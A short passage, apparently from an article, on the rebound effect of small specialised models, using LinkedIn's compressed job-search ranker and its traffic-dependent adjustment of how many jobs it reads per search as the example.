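Small specialised models can also have a rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads to more computation. Before LinkedIn compressed its ranker, most members got search results from retrieval alone, so the efficient model added computation to their searches instead of replacing a larger model. At busy times, Behdin and colleagues also cut the average number of jobs the model reads per search from 250 to 131. When traffic is low, they raise it to as many as 1,000, using idle capacity to improve the results.
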